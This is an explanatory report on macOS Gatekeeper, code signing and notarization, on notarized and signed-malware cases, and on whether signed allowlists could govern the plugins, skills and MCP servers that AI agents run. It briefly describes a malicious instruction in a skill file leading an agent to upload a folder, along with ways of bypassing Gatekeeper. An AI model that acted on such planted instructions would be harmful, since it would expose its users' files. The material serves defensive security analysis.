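# Apple's Gatekeeper and the Use of Signed Allowlists to Control AI Agent Tools

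## Code signing, allowlists and the tools of AI agents

Gatekeeper is the part of Apple's macOS that checks software from the internet before a Mac opens it. By default it blocks a download unless a registered developer has signed it and Apple has scanned it. Companies that run AI agents face a related problem. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and runs other people's software as it goes, such as a tool that searches a database or a package a colleague found on a marketplace. This software can do harm, and the person whose files and passwords it can reach has often never looked at it. An obvious remedy is to borrow Apple's approach and let the agent run only software on a signed allowlist, a list of approved software that a computer enforces by checking cryptographic signatures.

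### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

An imaginary company, Larkfield, publishes a program called invoice-reader, which opens PDF invoices and pulls out the totals. A customer who downloads it wants to know that the copy came from Larkfield and that nobody altered it on the way.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. The widely used formula SHA-256 gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whatever the file's size. Changing one letter in invoice-reader produces an entirely different hash, and nobody has found a practical way to build two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A customer who knows the right hash can therefore detect any change by hashing the download and comparing. skills.sh's *Agent Supply Chain Integrity*, a set of instructions for AI agents, applies this method to agent plugins. It gives steps for hashing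 every file in a plugin's folder, storing the results in a file called INTEGRITY.json, and later hashing everything again to compare. This check can be defeated if INTEGRITY.json is in the same folder, because somebody who can rewrite the plugin can also rewrite the stored hashes to match.

A digital signature deals with this. Larkfield generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everybody. The private key turns a file's hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that signature, but cannot make a new one. Write *m* for the file that Larkfield released, *H* for the hash formula, *sk* for the private key and *pk* for the public key. Larkfield computes

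*s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*m*))

and ships *s* along with the program. A customer who has received some copy *m′* computes

Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m′*), *s*)

which succeeds only if *m′* is the same file as *m* and the holder of *sk* made the signature. An attacker who changes the program would need a fresh signature to go with it, and cannot make one without *sk*.

The customer still has to know that *pk* is Larkfield's key and not an impostor's. A certificate ties a public key to a name, and an issuer, or certificate authority, signs it after checking who is asking. Computers come with a list of issuers whose keys they trust, so the customer's machine can trace invoice-reader to Larkfield's certificate and that certificate to an issuer on the list. For software that outside developers distribute to Macs, Apple is the issuer. A customer can also do without an issuer by accepting whatever key came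 with the first download and checking every later release against it. Engineers call this trust on first use, and it doesn't protect the first download.

If a thief copies Larkfield's private key, everything the thief signs will pass the check above. The issuer can then revoke the certificate by publishing a notice that it is no longer valid, and computers that look up the notice will stop accepting it. If the signatures carry reliable timestamps, those computers can still accept what Larkfield signed before the theft. A computer that never looks up the notice will keep accepting the thief's releases.

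All of this establishes who published a particular set of bytes. Larkfield could itself sign a version that copies every invoice to a stranger, and the signature would still be valid.

### Blocklists and default-deny

Even when a program has a valid signature, the computer needs a rule for deciding whether to run it. The two basic rules are blocklisting and default-deny. A blocklist names what is forbidden, and everything else is allowed. Antivirus software that checks for known malware works this way. Default-deny blocks everything except what somebody has expressly permitted, and the allowlist records those permissions.

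The two rules treat new software in opposite ways. Malware that an attacker finished this morning is not on any list yet, so a computer with a blocklist runs it and a computer with an allowlist does not. The allowlist would also block invoice-reader if Larkfield had released it this morning. Default-deny therefore delays useful software until somebody finds the time to approve it, and people who wait too long start looking for a way around the rule.

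An allowlist's strictness depends on what its entries match. An entry that matches a name is weak because anyone can give a program that name. One that matches a web address admits whatever the server at that address currently provides. A hash admits exactly one version of a program, so even fixing a typo requires a new entry. An entry that matches a signer admits everything that developer signs, including programs it has not written yet. This saves a great deal of work, but it admits some software that the list's maintainers have not seen, and relies on the developer to act in good faith and protect its private key.

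With a signed allowlist, the computer checks each tool's signature against the list. It also checks the signature on the list itself, so that nobody can add an entry unnoticed.

### How an agent runs a tool

Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining MCP* that a language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the client, takes the actions. ChatGPT, the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code are all clients.

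Suppose an employee asks an agent to add up last month's unpaid invoices. The client sends the model this request along with the name, purpose and inputs of each available tool. The model replies with structured text that names the tool invoice-reader and gives a folder as its input. No tool has run yet. The client parses the text, runs invoice-reader on the folder and adds the output to the conversation. The model then reads the totals and either proposes another call or writes its answer. A long task can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

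The client is therefore the natural place to check whether a tool is approved. An instruction to use only approved tools is just part of the text the model reads, and the model may fail to follow it. A check in the client works regardless of what the model writes, because the model can act only through the client.

### What the gate would have to control

Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes it as an open standard that Anthropic created. The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation compares it to a USB-C port because it gives AI applications one standard way to connect to outside systems. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol.

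A local MCP server runs on the user's machine. The client starts it as a process and exchanges messages with it directly, over a channel that the standard calls "stdio". Of everything an agent uses, a local server is the most like a Mac application, because its program files are on a disk, where someone can hash and sign them. Hugging Face's *MCP Key Concepts and Architecture* lists the network use of local servers as "None" and their security as "No exposure". Those entries fairly describe only the link between client and server, which an outsider on the internet cannot reach. The server itself can still open network connections and, unless a sandbox confines it, read whatever the user can read.

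A remote MCP server runs on its owner's machines, and the client reaches it at a web address. For example, the software company Upstash offers a plugin for its Context7 service, and the plugin's settings file, printed in Upstash's *Agent Plugins Explained*, lists a single server by its URL. The customer receives only this URL for the server, so the client can confirm that it has reached the right host but has no program to hash. The owner can replace the code behind the address at any time without sending customers anything new.

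Skills are more unusual things to sign, because much of their content is prose. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description. When the agent starts, it loads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before any request. The model can then tell when a skill is relevant without reading all of it. The folder may also hold scripts. But an instruction in SKILL.md to upload a folder before starting work could do as much damage as a script, because the model may carry it out with whatever tools it has. A hash can be used to detect changes to that instruction as well as to code, but judging whether the instruction is safe is much harder.

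A plugin is an installable package that contains skills, MCP server settings or both. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) gives the example of a deployment assistant. Its skill explains how an organization prepares a software release, checks that the service is healthy and rolls back if something breaks. Its MCP server connects the agent to the platform where these steps happen.

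Red Hat (2026) found that plugins for Claude Code ran without a sandbox and that every component had the user's full permissions. Updates were not tied to a fixed version or a content hash, so a user who reinstalled a plugin got whatever was on the publisher's main branch at that moment. A malicious change left there would reach everyone who installed the plugin afterward. Red Hat also pointed out that trust spreads along a chain, in which a skill invokes a command, the command calls a script and the script contacts an MCP server. A user who approves the skill also accepts the rest of the chain, whether or not they know what is in it.

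Agents also run code that no publisher has released. A model asked to add up invoices may write twenty lines of Python instead of using invoice-reader, and the client then runs them. Nobody could have put the hash of that code on an allowlist, because it was written seconds earlier and may never occur again in the same form. A strict default-deny policy would block all such model-generated code, leaving coding agents unable to run what they write and therefore of little use.

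### Agent Plugins 1.0

For some time each client had its own packaging for plugins. On August 6, 2026, a group of companies published Agent Plugins 1.0, a shared package format. Its steering committee came from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel, the web hosting company that started the proposal. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins* lists ChatGPT and Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code as the clients that supported the format at launch. Google joined as a maintainer the same day. Anthropic was on neither the committee nor the list of clients, as API Evangelist observed, even though the format relies heavily on Anthropic's skills.

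A plugin in this format is a folder. Its manifest, a short file called plugin.json, gives the plugin's name and the format version. Skills go in one fixed place and MCP server settings in another. A client can have its own subfolder for extra features, and other clients ignore that subfolder.

The Agent Plugins specification permits ten top-level fields in the manifest, and none of them is for a signature, a hash or a key. Adding a "signature" field would not help a publisher, since clients must report unknown fields and then ignore them. The manifest does have an author field, but it is free text, and clients must not reject a plugin merely because the author's email address is unrecognizable. Anyone could therefore publish a plugin with Larkfield's name in it. The version number is also free text, so two different sets of files can both be labeled 1.2.0. The specification does include some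 security rules, including one that requires clients to refuse any packaged file whose path leads outside the plugin's folder. According to the specification, however, these rules do not sandbox a plugin's program once it is running.

The designers left these things out on purpose. Kirschner, writing for the steering committee, assigns publisher identity, provenance, signatures, organizational policy, permissions and sandboxing to each client. Hou, Wang and Blount (2026), in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, defend the choice on Google's behalf, arguing that a code editor, a command-line program and a managed enterprise platform have different obligations to their users. They also note that the project openly lists the missing parts as matters for the future. Their argument is convincing for approval prompts and company policy, which do differ from one setting to the next,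 but less so for signatures. A standard place for a signature would not oblige any client to trust anyone, and without one, publishers cannot sign a plugin in a way that every client can read. The reserved space for client-specific data could hold a signature, but only the client that owns the space would look at it.

Meanwhile, clients and publishers use their own controls. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* explains that business customers can block particular plugins, restrict installation to marketplaces they manage, and approve or block MCP servers by URL, command or name. This allowlist is probably useful, but it matches only labels, so if somebody swaps the program behind an approved command, the entry still matches. Apache Magpie, a set of agent skills from the Apache Software Foundation, treats its signed source release as the authoritative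 copy and its marketplace entries as a convenience derived from it. But the shared format gives a client that installs from the marketplace no standard way to find and check the signature.

It is still unclear whether something like Gatekeeper would work for agents in practice. A signed allowlist would have to control which code an agent may run, even though some of that code sits on third-party servers and some does not exist until the model writes it. It is also unclear how much of the risk this would address, since an approved tool can still be harmful and a model can misuse one that isn't.

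## How Gatekeeper decides whether software may open

Apple developed Gatekeeper over many years, and accounts of it often disagree because they describe different versions of macOS. Apple announced code signing for the Mac in 2006 and shipped it in 2007, according to *A brief history of code signing on Macs* (2025), an article on the Mac blog The Eclectic Light Company. Gatekeeper arrived in 2012 with OS X Mountain Lion. Apple's developer talk *Gatekeeper and Developer ID* (2012) introduced it along with Developer ID, the certificate that Apple issues to developers who distribute software outside the Mac App Store.

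For the first seven years, software needed only a valid Developer ID signature to open. Apple introduced notarization, its automated malware scan, in 2018 and required it in stages during 2019. In 2024 Apple made Gatekeeper's blocks harder to override. The current release, macOS 27 Golden Gate, came out on September 14, 2026 (Tsai, *macOS 27 Golden Gate*, 2026), and had reached version 27.2.1 by November 9 (The Eclectic Light Company, *macOS 27*).

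### The quarantine mark

When a customer downloads Larkfield's invoice-reader, the web browser attaches a quarantine mark to the file. The mark is an extended attribute, which macOS stores with the file but outside its contents, so adding or removing it doesn't change the file's hash. A developer posting in Apple's *Gatekeeper* forum in 2026 listed the mark's four fields: a set of flags, a time, the program that added the mark and an identifier for the event.

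Gatekeeper depends on this mark to identify software that came from elsewhere. Apple engineers Jacobson and Yancey explained in *Advances in macOS Security* (2019) that web browsers, Messages and AirDrop add it, but that macOS doesn't require programs to do so. An app that fetches its own updates in the background generally adds no mark unless it runs in Apple's App Sandbox, which marks new files by default.

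### The signature and the certificate chain

An app looks like a single file, but it is really a folder, called a bundle, that holds the program along with its images and settings. The signature covers the program through a structure called the code directory, which lists the hashes of its parts. Hashing the code directory gives one short value, the cdhash. If *b*₁ to *b*ₙ are the parts and *H* is the hash formula, then in simplified form

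cdhash = *H*(*H*(*b*₁), *H*(*b*₂), …, *H*(*b*ₙ))

The cdhash changes if any part does, so it can stand for one exact version of a program.

When the customer opens invoice-reader, macOS computes the hashes again and compares them with the signed ones. It also follows the chain of certificates, which should lead from Larkfield's certificate through Apple's Developer ID authority to an Apple root certificate that the Mac already trusts.

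A Developer ID certificate lasts five years. Apple's *Developer ID* explains that an app keeps working after its certificate expires if the certificate was valid when the developer built the app. If the certificate for an installer package expires, however, the package will not run until the developer signs it again.

### The notarization ticket

Apple can't learn what is in the app from Larkfield's signature, so somebody has to send Apple a copy to scan. If the scan finds no problem, Apple issues a ticket, a record containing the cdhashes of the code it scanned. Apple publishes the ticket online, and the developer can also attach, or "staple", it to the app so that a Mac can read it without an internet connection.

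In Apple's 2019 talk *All About Notarization*, an engineer explained that Gatekeeper reads the ticket stapled to an app and also requests one from Apple's servers, then checks that the ticket matches the app's contents. A developer in Apple's forum logged the same steps on macOS 26.6.2. The Mac extracted the stapled ticket, registered it, contacted Apple and saved the app's hashes in a local database.

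Signing and notarization are separate steps that different people can perform. Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* describes a notarization ticket as proof that Apple checked a copy of the code and found no known malware. Anyone in the distribution chain may submit the copy, and stapling the ticket to the app does not break the developer's signature. A company with a developer account can therefore submit a supplier's unnotarized app to Apple. The Eclectic Light Company's *Gatekeeper and notarization in Sequoia* (2024) says developers often did this for one another in the early years of notarization.

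### The rule for "Notarized Developer ID"

macOS keeps its policy as a list of rules in a database. Szorc, in *A Primer on Gatekeeper*, prints the list from an older release. The rule that lets an ordinary notarized app run is named "Notarized Developer ID", and it has four conditions. The long numbers in two of them are standard identifiers for fields inside a certificate.

- `anchor apple generic`: the chain of certificates behind the signature ends at an Apple root certificate.
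- `certificate 1[field.1.2.840.113635.100.6.2.6] exists`: the certificate one step above the developer's has a field that marks it as Apple's Developer ID authority. Apple runs other authorities too, and a certificate from one of those would fail here.
- `certificate leaf[field.1.2.840.113635.100.6.1.13] exists`: the developer's own certificate has a field that marks it as a Developer ID certificate for signing apps. Certificates for signing installer packages have a different field.
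- `notarized`: Apple's notarization service has approved this code, as shown by a ticket.

The rule joins these conditions with "and", so all four must hold. Nothing in the rule mentions Larkfield, or what invoice-reader does.

Gatekeeper's certificate conditions act as an allowlist of signers that includes every registered developer. The notarization condition narrows this to particular versions, because a notarization ticket lists hashes. Apple therefore maintains a very large list of approved hashes without choosing the entries by hand.

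Some neighboring rules admit software from the Mac App Store. Judging by their numbering, about 2,700 others each admit a single program by its cdhash. A rule named "Unnotarized Developer ID" refuses apps whose developer certificate has a date stamp of April 8, 2019 or later. Notarized apps' certificates can have the same stamp, but Gatekeeper still admits these apps because each rule has a priority and the "Notarized Developer ID" rule ranks higher.

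Szorc's list is old, but its main parts still seem to be in use. Forum posts from 2026 show that macOS 26 reports "Notarized Developer ID" for apps that pass. They also describe a new installer certificate whose issuing authority has the same identifying field.

### Known malware and revoked certificates

Apple also keeps a blocklist. XProtect, the antivirus software in macOS, compares programs with patterns found in known malware. According to Apple's *Understand how XProtect works*, it scans an app when the app first opens, when the app's files change and when new patterns arrive. Macs check for new patterns daily by default. A pattern can catch a malware variant that Apple has never seen, whereas notarization records match only exact files. But notarization updates reach Macs much more often, and they can stop an app that has already run.

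Sources disagree about whether XProtect scans all software when it first opens. Apple's *Review Gatekeeper security technology and runtime protection* states that macOS checks all software for known malicious content the first time it opens, however it arrived. The Eclectic Light Company's *Can you disable Gatekeeper and XProtect?* (2026) reports that macOS 26 may skip the XProtect scan if the signature, ticket and hashes are all in order. Both could be right if Apple counts a match with its notarization records as a check for known malware, though Apple does not say that it does.

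Gatekeeper also asks Apple whether a developer's certificate is still good. Apple can withdraw its approval in two ways:

- It can revoke the certificate. Apps signed with it can then no longer be installed, and copies already on a Mac will not launch.
- It can revoke a ticket, which affects only the version that the ticket covers. Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution* recommends this to developers who discover that somebody has used their key to release unauthorized software.

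These lookups could reveal which apps a person opens. Apple says the lookups have never included the user's Apple Account or the device's identity, and that it does not log the IP addresses associated with certificate checks.

### The user's consent

An app that passes still needs the user's approval the first time it opens. The prompt guards against an attacker disguising a program as a document so that somebody will double-click it. It can also show where the file came from, using information the browser stored with the quarantine mark.

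The Eclectic Light Company's *How can you run code that hasn't been notarised?* (2026) includes a timed log of one launch on macOS 26.6.1. The app had no notarisation ticket, and the tester had loosened the Mac's settings so that it could open. Gatekeeper began its assessment about 0.06 seconds after the double-click, once macOS had looked at the signature. The online search for a ticket took 0.2 seconds and the XProtect scan another 0.14. The tester then took 1.4 seconds to click the button in the prompt, about three-quarters of the launch time. Afterward macOS changed the flags in the quarantine mark to record that the app had been cleared, so the prompt does not appear every time.

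### Five copies of invoice-reader

Suppose a customer uses a browser to download five different copies of invoice-reader onto a current Mac with an Apple processor and default settings. The alerts are based on Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac* and the Eclectic Light Company's tests.

| Copy | Deciding check | What the customer sees | Way past a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed and notarized | Every automatic check passes, so the customer decides | A question about whether to open an app from the internet | None needed |
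| Signed with a Developer ID but not notarized | Gatekeeper finds no ticket in the app or online | An alert that Apple could not verify the app is free of malware | "Open Anyway" in System Settings |
| Unsigned | macOS finds no signature | An offer to move the app to the Trash | No tested setting worked; somebody must sign it first |
| Altered after signing | The hashes do not match the signature | An alert that the app can't be opened, with an offer to move it to the Trash | No tested setting worked; somebody must sign it again |
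| Signed with a certificate that Apple has revoked | The revocation check fails | An alert that the app will damage the computer | None while the certificate remains revoked |

Macs with Apple's own processors have never run completely unsigned programs, so the unsigned copy is more restricted than many older guides suggest. The Eclectic Light Company could not open an unsigned program under any of the settings it tried. A program needs at least an ad hoc signature, which protects the code's integrity but does not name a developer.

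Gatekeeper also blocks good software by mistake. Tsai (2024), in *Sequoia Removes Gatekeeper Contextual Menu Override*, reported that a significant number of customers saw a "damaged" alert for notarized apps, apparently after downloading a new version of an app they already had. Tsai, who sells Mac software, could not reproduce the fault. Another developer described in Apple's forum one Mac that could not read a valid ticket, although identical copies worked on other Macs. A user who gets one of these alerts can't easily tell such a fault from tampering.

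### How a developer gets through

Larkfield first joins the Apple Developer Program. Its Account Holder then creates the Developer ID certificate, which only someone in that role can do, according to Apple's *Signing your apps for Gatekeeper*. Larkfield must sign each release from the inside out. If invoice-reader contains a separate updater, Larkfield signs the updater first, then whatever contains it, and the whole bundle last. Signing the updater later would change its files and break any signature already placed around them. Each signature must also include a secure timestamp.

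Larkfield must also turn on the hardened runtime, a set of protections that macOS applies to the app while it runs. These protections

- stop the app from running machine code that no signature covers;
- let the app load only libraries signed by Apple or by the app's own developer;
- ignore certain environment variables that could slip another library into the app;
- prevent other programs from attaching a debugger to read or change its memory.

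Some legitimate apps cannot work under the hardened runtime's restrictions. A program with a JavaScript engine may need to generate machine code as it runs, and a music editor may need to load plug-ins from other companies. The developer can get an exception through an entitlement, a permission written into the app's signature. Developers choose most of these exceptions themselves, and each one weakens the protection, but Apple's notary service generally rejects apps with the entitlement that allows debugging. An app under the hardened runtime also needs an entitlement to ask the user for access to things such as the camera or the address book.

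The hardened runtime mainly protects invoice-reader from other software. It does not confine invoice-reader the way a sandbox would, so the app can still send an invoice to any server.

Larkfield then uploads the app as a ZIP archive, a disk image or an installer package. Apple's engineers reported in a 2019 talk that 99% of submissions over the previous year got an answer within 15 minutes. According to Apple's current documentation, the scan usually takes less than an hour. If the app fails, a log lists the problems, such as a component without a valid signature. If it passes, Larkfield staples the ticket and publishes the app on its own website. As of 2019, command-line tools could not hold a stapled ticket, so Gatekeeper had to find their tickets online.

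The notarization scan checks for malicious content and signing faults. It does not assess whether an app is useful, honest or well made, and some malware has passed it. Apple stresses that notarization "is not App Review". For the Mac App Store, Apple reviews each app before accepting it, signs it and requires it to run in a sandbox, and can later remove it from the store.

### Overriding a refusal

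Until 2024, a user could override a refusal in a few seconds by Control-clicking the app, choosing Open and confirming. Apple removed this shortcut in macOS Sequoia, as MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Makes It Harder to Override Gatekeeper Security* (2024) reported.

The user must now try to open the app, dismiss the alert and click "Open Anyway" near the bottom of the Privacy & Security page in System Settings. Apple's *Open an app by overriding security settings* notes that the button is available for about an hour and that the user has to enter a login password. The Eclectic Light Company's *Living with(out) notarization* (2024) shows another warning during this process. macOS then saves the app as an exception, and the user can open it with a double-click from then on.

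Apple calls overriding these settings the most common way that Macs get infected, so it wanted to slow people down. The change annoyed experienced users. Tsai quotes the journalist Jason Snell, who accepted the motive but called the new procedure "ridiculous". Tsai also doubts that many people would find the button without help. The extra steps probably stop some careless clicks, but they are less effective against an attacker who supplies instructions, because a victim who believes the app is genuine can follow those instructions through System Settings too.

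An administrator can loosen the policy for a whole Mac by running `sudo spctl --master-disable`, which adds an "Anywhere" option to the menu of permitted sources, and then selecting that option. In the Eclectic Light Company's tests on macOS 26.6 and 26.6.1, Gatekeeper and XProtect both kept running with "Anywhere" selected, and the Mac still refused apps with broken signatures. The only change was that the Mac also accepted signed apps that Apple had not notarized. These results contradict Apple's documentation, which still states that users can disable Gatekeeper completely. The company's account is more convincing than Apple's brief statement, at least for macOS 26, because a log of individual checks supports it.

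It is less certain whether macOS 27 behaves the same way. In January 2026, The Eclectic Light Company's *What's happening with code signing and future macOS?* reported that Apple had announced no change to its requirements for certificates, notarization or ad hoc signing. Apple's current deployment guide for organizations still describes user overrides.

An organization can change these rules on the Macs it manages. Through device management, software that controls a company's computers remotely, it can

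- limit employees to apps from the App Store;
- prevent them from overriding a refusal;
- accept software signed with identities other than Apple's Developer ID;
- turn off Gatekeeper, which on macOS 26 had the same limited effect as choosing "Anywhere".

Preventing overrides matters most for security, because it takes the decision away from the person an attacker is trying to fool. Accepting other identities lets a company run its own signed software without asking Apple to notarize it.

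### Why some apps open from a random location

A signature covers what is inside an app's bundle, but an app may also load files from the folder that contains it. Suppose invoice-reader looks for plug-ins in a folder next to itself. An attacker could put the genuine, notarized app in a ZIP archive beside a malicious plug-in and offer the archive for download. The app's signature would still be valid, because the attacker changed nothing inside the bundle. The customer would approve invoice-reader, which would then load the plug-in.

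To prevent this, Gatekeeper sometimes opens a newly downloaded app from a random, read-only location. When invoice-reader runs from there, it finds no plug-in beside it. Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS* describes the measure as a defense against malicious plug-ins distributed with harmless apps. Developers can avoid the relocation by shipping the app and its files in a signed disk image, because the signature covers everything in the image.

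The relocation can also break legitimate software. One developer on Apple's forum had made a troubleshooting program that a bank sent to customers in a ZIP archive, with some resources in separate files next to the app. On a Mac, the app opened from the random location and could not find those files.

### What Gatekeeper leaves alone

Gatekeeper enforces notarization only on software with a quarantine mark. If the mark is missing, macOS still looks for a notarization ticket but does not require one to open the app. In the 2026 tests, an app with only an ad hoc signature went to the Trash when it had the mark and opened without any warning when it did not. macOS refused unsigned apps and apps with broken signatures whether or not they had the mark. Because unmarked software does not need to be notarized, developers can run what they build on their own Macs without sending every version to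 Apple.

Common command-line tools such as curl and scp add no quarantine mark, so a program downloaded with them can run without notarization. Installers can also leave an app unmarked. A developer of the security product Elastic Endpoint explained on Apple's forum that its installer unpacks the app with the command-line tool tar, which doesn't add the mark. A user can also delete the mark with a single command.

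If a command-line program does have the mark, Gatekeeper checks it. Before macOS Catalina, released in 2019, Gatekeeper checked only software opened through the system's usual launching service, which the Finder and the Dock use. Catalina extended the signature and notarization requirements to all marked software, no matter how another program loads it. One difference, according to Jacobson and Yancey, is that standalone programs and libraries do not need the user's approval on first launch.

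Even a downloaded app can later leave Gatekeeper's scope if another program completely overwrites it, because Apple then treats it as locally built, according to SC Media's *macOS Gatekeeper vulnerability allows app replacement* (2026).

Scripts are harder to classify because a script is text that another program reads and carries out. When somebody types `bash setup.sh` in a terminal, macOS starts bash, which Apple has signed, and bash reads setup.sh. The Developer ID rule applies to bash, not to the script. Double-clicking a marked script in the Finder can still bring up a warning, and macOS scans some script text for malware. A developer whose app froze on macOS 26.2 traced the delay to XProtect, which was scanning an AppleScript (a script in Apple's automation language) before the app could run it. Like any blocklist, this scan is likely to miss a new malicious script.

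A property list is a text file that can instruct launchd, the part of macOS that runs background jobs, to start a program automatically. Apple recently extended quarantine to these files. Tsai's notes on macOS 27 quote the security researcher Patrick Wardle, who pointed out that launchd no longer loads property lists with the quarantine mark.

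## How well Gatekeeper and code signing have kept malware out

Attackers have run malware on Macs by getting it through Apple's scan, signing it under a stolen or false identity, exploiting flaws that stop Gatekeeper's check from running, and persuading users to bypass the check. Researchers, many of whom work for companies that sell Mac security software, write up the malware that gets through, while the downloads Gatekeeper blocks are rarely reported. Their reports are therefore good evidence of how Gatekeeper fails, but much weaker evidence of how often it fails.

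### Malware that Apple notarized

In August 2020 a Twitter user named Peter Dantini noticed that homebrew.sh was pushing a fake update for Adobe Flash Player. The site's address imitated brew.sh, the real site of a popular developer tool called Homebrew. Fake Flash updates were a common way to spread adware. macOS normally blocked them because they weren't notarized, but Apple had notarized these installers. Objective-See, a nonprofit that studies Mac malware, identified them as Shlayer, which the antivirus company Kaspersky had called the most prevalent malware family on Macs. As far as Objective-See knew, nobody had found notarized malware before.

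Apple revoked the certificates on August 28, the day Dantini spotted the campaign. By August 30 the site was serving new, nearly identical installers, which Apple had also notarized. Their timestamp showed that the attackers had signed them on August 28 under another Developer ID, probably after the first revocation. Intego's *Apple notarizes dozens of Mac malware samples* counted more than 40 samples and at least three Developer IDs.

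It is unclear why the scan missed such a well-known family. SC Magazine's *Apple notarization process, meant to protect, approved Shlayer malware* quotes Thomas Reed of the security company Malwarebytes, who said that either Apple could detect Shlayer and the attackers had easily defeated the detection, or Apple had nothing in place to detect it. Shlayer was hard to scan for because it kept its main program encrypted inside an image file and decoded it only when the installer ran. *Notarized Mac Malware* (2020), a collection of reactions to the case, quotes the security tester Cedric Owens, who had gotten simulated attack software notarized a year earlier and reported it to Apple.

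ChillyHell, a backdoor that lets an attacker control a computer remotely, went unnoticed for much longer. It can also download more malware and try to crack the passwords of the Mac's users. *ChillyHell* (Saljooki and Zirnhelt, 2025) describes a copy that Apple notarized in 2021 and that sat on a public Dropbox link from that year on. Saljooki and Zirnhelt work for Jamf, which sells management and security software for Apple devices. Jamf found the copy in 2025 while routinely analyzing files on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploads with many antivirus products. Apple revoked the certificates quickly once Jamf got in touch, but by then the notarization had been valid for about four years.

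In two more recent cases, the attackers kept the harmful part out of the app that Apple scanned. *From ClickFix to code signed* (Xhaflaire, 2025) describes a new version of MacSync, a family of data-stealing malware, that posed as the installer for a messaging app. Once open, the notarized app checked for an internet connection, downloaded a script, removed the script's quarantine mark and ran it. Jamf noticed because its detection rule for deliberately garbled scripts flagged one that had started from a signed app. Apple had not yet revoked anything when Jamf analyzed the app. It revoked the certificate after Jamf's report, but Xhaflaire does not say how long after.

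CrashStealer used a similar method in 2026. Xhaflaire's *CrashStealer* (2026) reports that a notarized installer called Werkbit Setup downloaded a second program that posed as Apple's crash reporter. This program collected browser data and saved passwords, and looked for about 80 cryptocurrency wallet extensions and 14 password managers. The website gave the installer only to visitors who entered a meeting PIN, which probably kept it away from automated scanners. Jamf had seen an unfinished version of the second program on VirusTotal in early May, and was detecting the program on real Macs by early July. iTnews' *Apple-notarised CrashStealer malware poses as macOS crash-reporting app* reports that the attackers had registered their own Apple developer account and that Apple revoked its credentials after hearing from Jamf. The installer's web domain was registered in late June, so the notarized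 installer was probably in use for only a few weeks.

A better scanner might have caught Shlayer, because the malicious program was in the files that Apple received. It would have had less evidence in the other two cases. Many legitimate apps also download files after they open, and an attacker can wait until after Apple's scan to put anything harmful on the server. Anyone who reviews software before approving it will have the same difficulty with a program that fetches its instructions later.

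Outsiders found the malware in all four cases, and discovery generally took longer than revocation. Apple may have caught other notarized malware by itself and revoked it quietly, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) pointed out. Nobody outside Apple can tell how many such cases there have been.

### Stolen, bought and fraudulent certificates

A certificate is supposed to show who is responsible for a program, but this helps little if the name on it belongs to a victim or to no real person or company. The large studies of this problem cover Windows, where dozens of commercial issuers provide certificates, whereas only Apple issues Developer IDs.

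Kim, Kwon and Dumitras published the first systematic study of signed malware, *Certified Malware*, in 2017. They started with antivirus reports from 10.9 million computers that ran Symantec's products, filtered out adware and other merely unwanted programs, and examined 153,853 signed files. They required detections from at least 20 antivirus products to count a file as malware. Only 325 files met this threshold, and a threshold of five would have raised the number to 1,136.

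Of the 325 files, 189 had proper signatures, and 109 of those signatures were still valid when the researchers checked. Most of the other 136 files had signatures that did not match their contents, usually because somebody had copied the signature from a legitimate program. Verifying a copied signature exposes it, because the hashes differ, but the researchers found that 34 antivirus products could stop detecting known malware after somebody pasted a legitimate signature onto it.

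The researchers then grouped files by certificate. If a certificate had signed both malware and harmless software, they inferred that a thief was using it as well as its real owner. If it had signed only malware, they suspected that somebody had obtained it under a false identity. They identified 72 certificates that attackers had probably compromised and 27 that issuers had given to people posing as real companies. Eight of the owners confirmed the abuse, and five of them had not known about it.

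An attacker can also buy a certificate without breaking into a software company. In *Issued for Abuse*, Kozák, Gates and colleagues (2018) studied four leading vendors in the underground certificate trade. The vendors seemed to get their certificates directly from legitimate issuers, which they deceived by using shell companies or the names of real companies.

Revocation is the main remedy, and its effect depends on the revocation date the issuer sets. Suppose a thief copies Larkfield's key in March and signs malware in April, and Larkfield notices in June. If the issuer sets the date in June, the April malware stays valid because its timestamp is earlier. If the issuer sets the date in January to be safe, everything Larkfield itself has signed since then also stops working. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) showed that issuers do get these dates wrong and leave signed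 malware valid after revocation. It also found that revocation notices sometimes failed to reach users' computers, which went on trusting the revoked certificates.

A much larger study suggests that these problems persist. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, collected 3,216,113 signed malicious Windows files, most of them signed after 2017. About 1.3 million were malware and the others were unwanted programs such as adware. Their findings about the malware signed with certificates from recognized issuers included the following:

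| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Certificates that had signed malware | 11,797 |
| Certificates among these that issuers had revoked | 2,072 (17.56%) |
| Malware files signed with these certificates | 228,206 |
| Files that still passed Microsoft's signature check, including its revocation check | 91,346 (about 40%) |

The revocation rate in the 2017 study was 24%, but that figure is hard to compare with the later one because it is based on only 111 certificates. Zhao and colleagues also found that revocations were concentrated among recently issued certificates, which suggests that issuers have improved and that a backlog of old certificates lowers the overall rate.

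Signed malware was first detected on VirusTotal an average of 51 days after its signing date, or 66 days if it was signed with a stolen key. These figures probably understate the delay, since the data excludes malware that too few antivirus products recognize. The owners of stolen certificates often didn't know anything was wrong, and 78% of the certificates were still used to sign harmless software after the theft. Revoking such a certificate can therefore hurt honest customers. Apple can avoid some of this damage by revoking the notarization ticket for a single version.

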